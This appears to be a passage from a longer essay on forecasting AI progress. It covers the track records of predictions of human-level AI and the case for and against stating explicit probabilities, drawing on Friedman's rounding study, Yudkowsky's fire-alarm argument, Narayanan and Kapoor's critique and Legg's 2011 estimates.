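Benchmark scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected, but many broad predictions gave dates that were too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned web page from AI Forecast Ledger, lists four of five settled forecasts as wrong. The four include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and become smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct forecast was of a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the tournament's participants had thought very unlikely. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate does not apply to researchers in general.

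Until human-level AI arrives, the only predicted dates for it that can fail are those that have already passed. A prediction of 2015 has failed, but nobody can yet say whether 2060 is too late. The 15 failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala found therefore can't show that researchers are generally too optimistic. Forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed date don't have this problem, because the score can be higher or lower than expected.

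The two patterns may also reflect a difference between passing tests and doing useful work. Developers can train directly for a benchmark, whereas a company that wants an AI agent to serve its customers has to fit it into existing systems and win people's trust. Observer's account of 2025 is roughly consistent with this, since it describes coding and research agents improving enormously while shopping agents disappointed the companies that tried them. If that is typical, a forecaster who underestimated progress on a benchmark should move their date for human-level AI earlier by less than the error suggests.

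But forecasts about effects outside the laboratory are sometimes too low. In the 2025 survey whose benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, participants underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

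## Arguments for and against giving explicit probabilities

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress in AI, so it is reasonable to ask whether they should give probabilities at all. Critics object that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Defenders reply that people who avoid numbers are still guessing, and that a forecast worded with a term like "likely" is too vague to check.

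### What numbers make possible

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro's government. They told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote this expected people to understand "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant favourable odds. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the case to show the harm vague wording can do. If the Joint Chiefs had given Kennedy a number, he could have compared their view with his own.

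Numbers also let people check whether a set of beliefs is consistent. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) imagines two people, one who puts the risk that AI will cause human extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that someone will use AI in a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second sees an 80% chance. After such an attack happens, the first person raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand, while the second raises theirs only to 10.2%.

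Only the second person's numbers are consistent. The first person's 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the total they stated. Hickman seems to have missed this error in her own example. Nobody could have found it if the first person had only said "very unlikely".

A third benefit is that readers can follow how a forecast changes. Hickman, who works at Metaculus, points to its question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters gave 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. These percentages are easier to follow than a series of articles saying "probably won't" or "a distinct possibility", though one example can't show how often forecasters move in the right direction.

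If a researcher raises her probability of human-level AI by 2035 from 30% to 40% after a system passes an intermediate test, readers can work out that she considers the pass about 1.6 times as likely if human-level AI is coming by then as if it isn't. Readers can also score her forecast in 2035, which they couldn't do if she had said only that human-level AI was "getting close".

### How much accuracy rounding loses

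Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise probabilities are more accurate than rough ones. They analysed 888,328 forecasts that volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They rounded every forecast to the middle of a broader category and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three categories (low, medium and high), any forecast above 67% became 83.3%.

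If an event has a 95% chance of happening, a forecaster who states 95% has an expected Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Rounding to 83.3% adds (0.95 − 0.833)² ≈ 0.0136, which makes the expected score about 29% worse.

The table gives the median increase in Brier score over the questions:

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
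| Trained, working in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

The percentages for superforecasters are high partly because their original scores were close to zero. Untrained people lost almost no accuracy with seven categories, so a scale of seven clearly defined phrases would have served them about as well as percentages. Education and mathematical ability did not predict who benefited from precision, but an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning helped.

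These results are weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. On average, forecasters made their predictions only 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't describe forecasts over several years. For forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, rounding slightly improved the typical score but worsened the average score. Many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are below 14%, so ordinary forecasters' precision may be least useful for those estimates.

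### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no clear sign that human-level AI is near will come in time. If he is right, people who distrust forecasts can't rely on such a sign instead. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time.

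Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicts that no sign before AGI itself will have this effect, because people will be able to dispute each one.

He also argues that researchers have little basis for their sense of how far away AGI is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or 50. Researchers also judge the difficulty by their current tools, which improve quickly.

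At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. Most had just agreed that AGI was very far off, but after a silence only two answered, both tentatively. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, the best score rose from 50–60% to about 70%.

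The historical examples are less convincing than the panel, because Yudkowsky chose two famous mistakes. To find out how informative "50 years away" is, we would also have to count the times experts called a technology distant and it did take decades. The panel's silence is better evidence that its members had no detailed model behind their confidence, though it's only one panel.

By his argument, milestones are less useful as public alarms, but they can still be evidence. He thinks the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so passing one is partly evidence that the task was easy. Even so, AlphaGo's victory made him expect AI techniques to go further toward generality. His prediction of continued disagreement has held up so far, since even GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 did not bring agreement that AGI had arrived.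 Anyone who intends to act when a milestone is reached should therefore choose the milestone and the action beforehand, rather than wait for general agreement.

For forecasts, the argument supports wide distributions. One reader of the essay gave the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of further rolls is 20. A forecaster in a similar position could correctly say "about 20 years" every year until the year before AGI, but a listener might conclude that there is no hurry. It would be more informative to state a 5% chance each year, which means about a 40% chance within ten years.

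### Reference classes, models and track records

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects are more achievable and more useful, so their argument applies only partly to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

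Critics of explicit probabilities point out that most risk estimates depend on a reference class, which is a set of similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in estimating how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

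Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the usual reply, that every event is unique in some way and its reference class depends on how one defines it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree. A poor reference class is a good reason to give a wide range of probabilities, and it also makes any figure harder to justify to a sceptic. Governments need that justification more than private forecasters do, because their policies may restrict what people can do.

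Narayanan and Kapoor also find no reliable model of AI risk. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using nuclear test data to calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Models of AI progress rest on much weaker assumptions, for example that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain.

Hickman replies that everyone has an implicit model, including these critics. The critics write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a claim about probabilities. Decisions can also imply a probability when nobody states one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion accident. It is worthwhile if the chance without it is above 2%, so an official who rejects it purely because of the cost is acting as if the chance were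 lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This is a sensible way to find policies that people with different estimates of the risk can support. But whether those policies are enough still depends on how large the risk is.

Their strongest objection concerns track records. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never states less than 1%. If the true probabilities $q$ are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by only

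$$\int_0^{0.01} (0.01 - q)^2\, dq = \frac{0.01^3}{3} \approx 0.0000003$$

Luck changes the score on a single question about a million times as much as the difference in skill between the two forecasters does. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably identifying the better forecaster would take on the order of a trillion questions if the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than anyone has collected about AI, so nobody can tell from a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions whether their estimate of a very rare disaster is 100 times too high.

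The objection is weaker for forecasts of human-level AI by a given date, because many forecasters put the probability well above 1%. They can build a track record by predicting nearer milestones, though this is only indirect evidence of how well they predict human-level AI. Hickman suggests placing less trust in people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress.

### False precision, anchors, interests and definitions

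Some experts avoid numbers because they feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly "conveys more precision than is warranted", according to *Communicating Uncertainty*. A forecast of 37% can sound like the result of a careful calculation. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish the probability of a claim from the analyst's confidence in that estimate. A forecaster might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to the success of a new technology they know nothing about, but only the second estimate is likely to change after an hour of reading. A forecaster can state both the probability and how much it might change.

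Experiments with national security professionals give mixed evidence on whether explicit probabilities do harm. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that decision makers given numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. But professionals who had to produce the estimates themselves became more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by security officials and finds them overwhelmingly overconfident, although two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. That improvement supports training forecasters before asking them for numbers.

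A well-known estimate can also anchor later ones. Suppose three people independently estimate a risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, then see a published median of 5% and each move halfway toward it. Their estimates become 3%, 5% and 12.5%, so they appear to agree more although nobody has learned anything about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the published medians of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament will have this effect. Organisers can limit the problem by collecting each person's estimate and reasons before revealing anyone else's.

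People who sell or fund AI may benefit from particular forecasts. A company seeking investment gains if investors expect AGI soon, and a company facing regulation gains if officials think the risk is small. Who joins a group can also bias its forecasts, even if its members have no financial stake. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These are reasons to discount forecasts, but readers need numbers to compare insiders' forecasts with outsiders'. Legg chose 2025 before he co-founded DeepMind, so his interest in the company can't explain his original choice of date, though it could affect how he revises it.

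Shifting definitions can make a precise forecast nearly useless. In 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, on a question that defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy. Refusing to give a number would not have fixed the definition, and they could see the problem because the criteria were published.

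### Legg's two answers

In the 2011 interview, Legg gave exact years for human-level AI (2018, 2028 and 2050) but was much less definite about extinction. When Kruel asked about the chance that badly done AI would cause human extinction, Legg replied that it depended on the definitions. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

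A reader can see from the three years how likely he thought an early or late arrival was, but not how firmly he held those estimates. The reader can also compare the years with the log-normal distribution he published that December, which they do not fit. He could at least base the years on trends in computing power and data, while he had no comparable trend for extinction.

Legg was more open about the weak basis for his answer on extinction, but he evidently did not consider the risk negligible. The $1 billion precaution is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, so the decision would be the same at 5% and at 50%. But a precaution that is worthwhile only above 20% would be justified at 50% and not at 5%, and Legg did not say which figure he found more plausible.

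It is also unclear whether he meant the risk from all human-level AI or only from AI that is badly done, as in Kruel's question. If he meant only badly done AI, and thought there was a 20% chance of developers doing it badly, the overall risk from human-level AI would be 1% to 10%. Readers would have learned more from a follow-up question about the condition than from a more precise estimate.

### Publishing a more useful forecast

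A forecaster can keep most of the benefits of numbers by adding a few details. For example, someone who gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2035 should define what would count and say how firm the estimate is, perhaps that another week of research could easily move it to 35% or 65%.

She can then make it conditional on an intermediate test. Suppose she gives human-level AI by 2035 a 70% chance if a system meets a clearly defined version of Legg's games milestone by the end of 2028, and 35% if none does. If $m$ is her probability that a system will meet it in time, her numbers imply

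$$0.70\,m + 0.35\,(1 - m) = 0.50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 43\%$$

If she actually thinks the milestone has only a 10% chance, at least one of her other numbers is wrong. The conditional forecast also commits her to a response before the result is known.

Whenever a forecaster changes her forecast, she should publish the old number, the new one and the reason. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether she has learned something about AI or changed the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning in detail, even though they reject its probabilities as a basis for policy.
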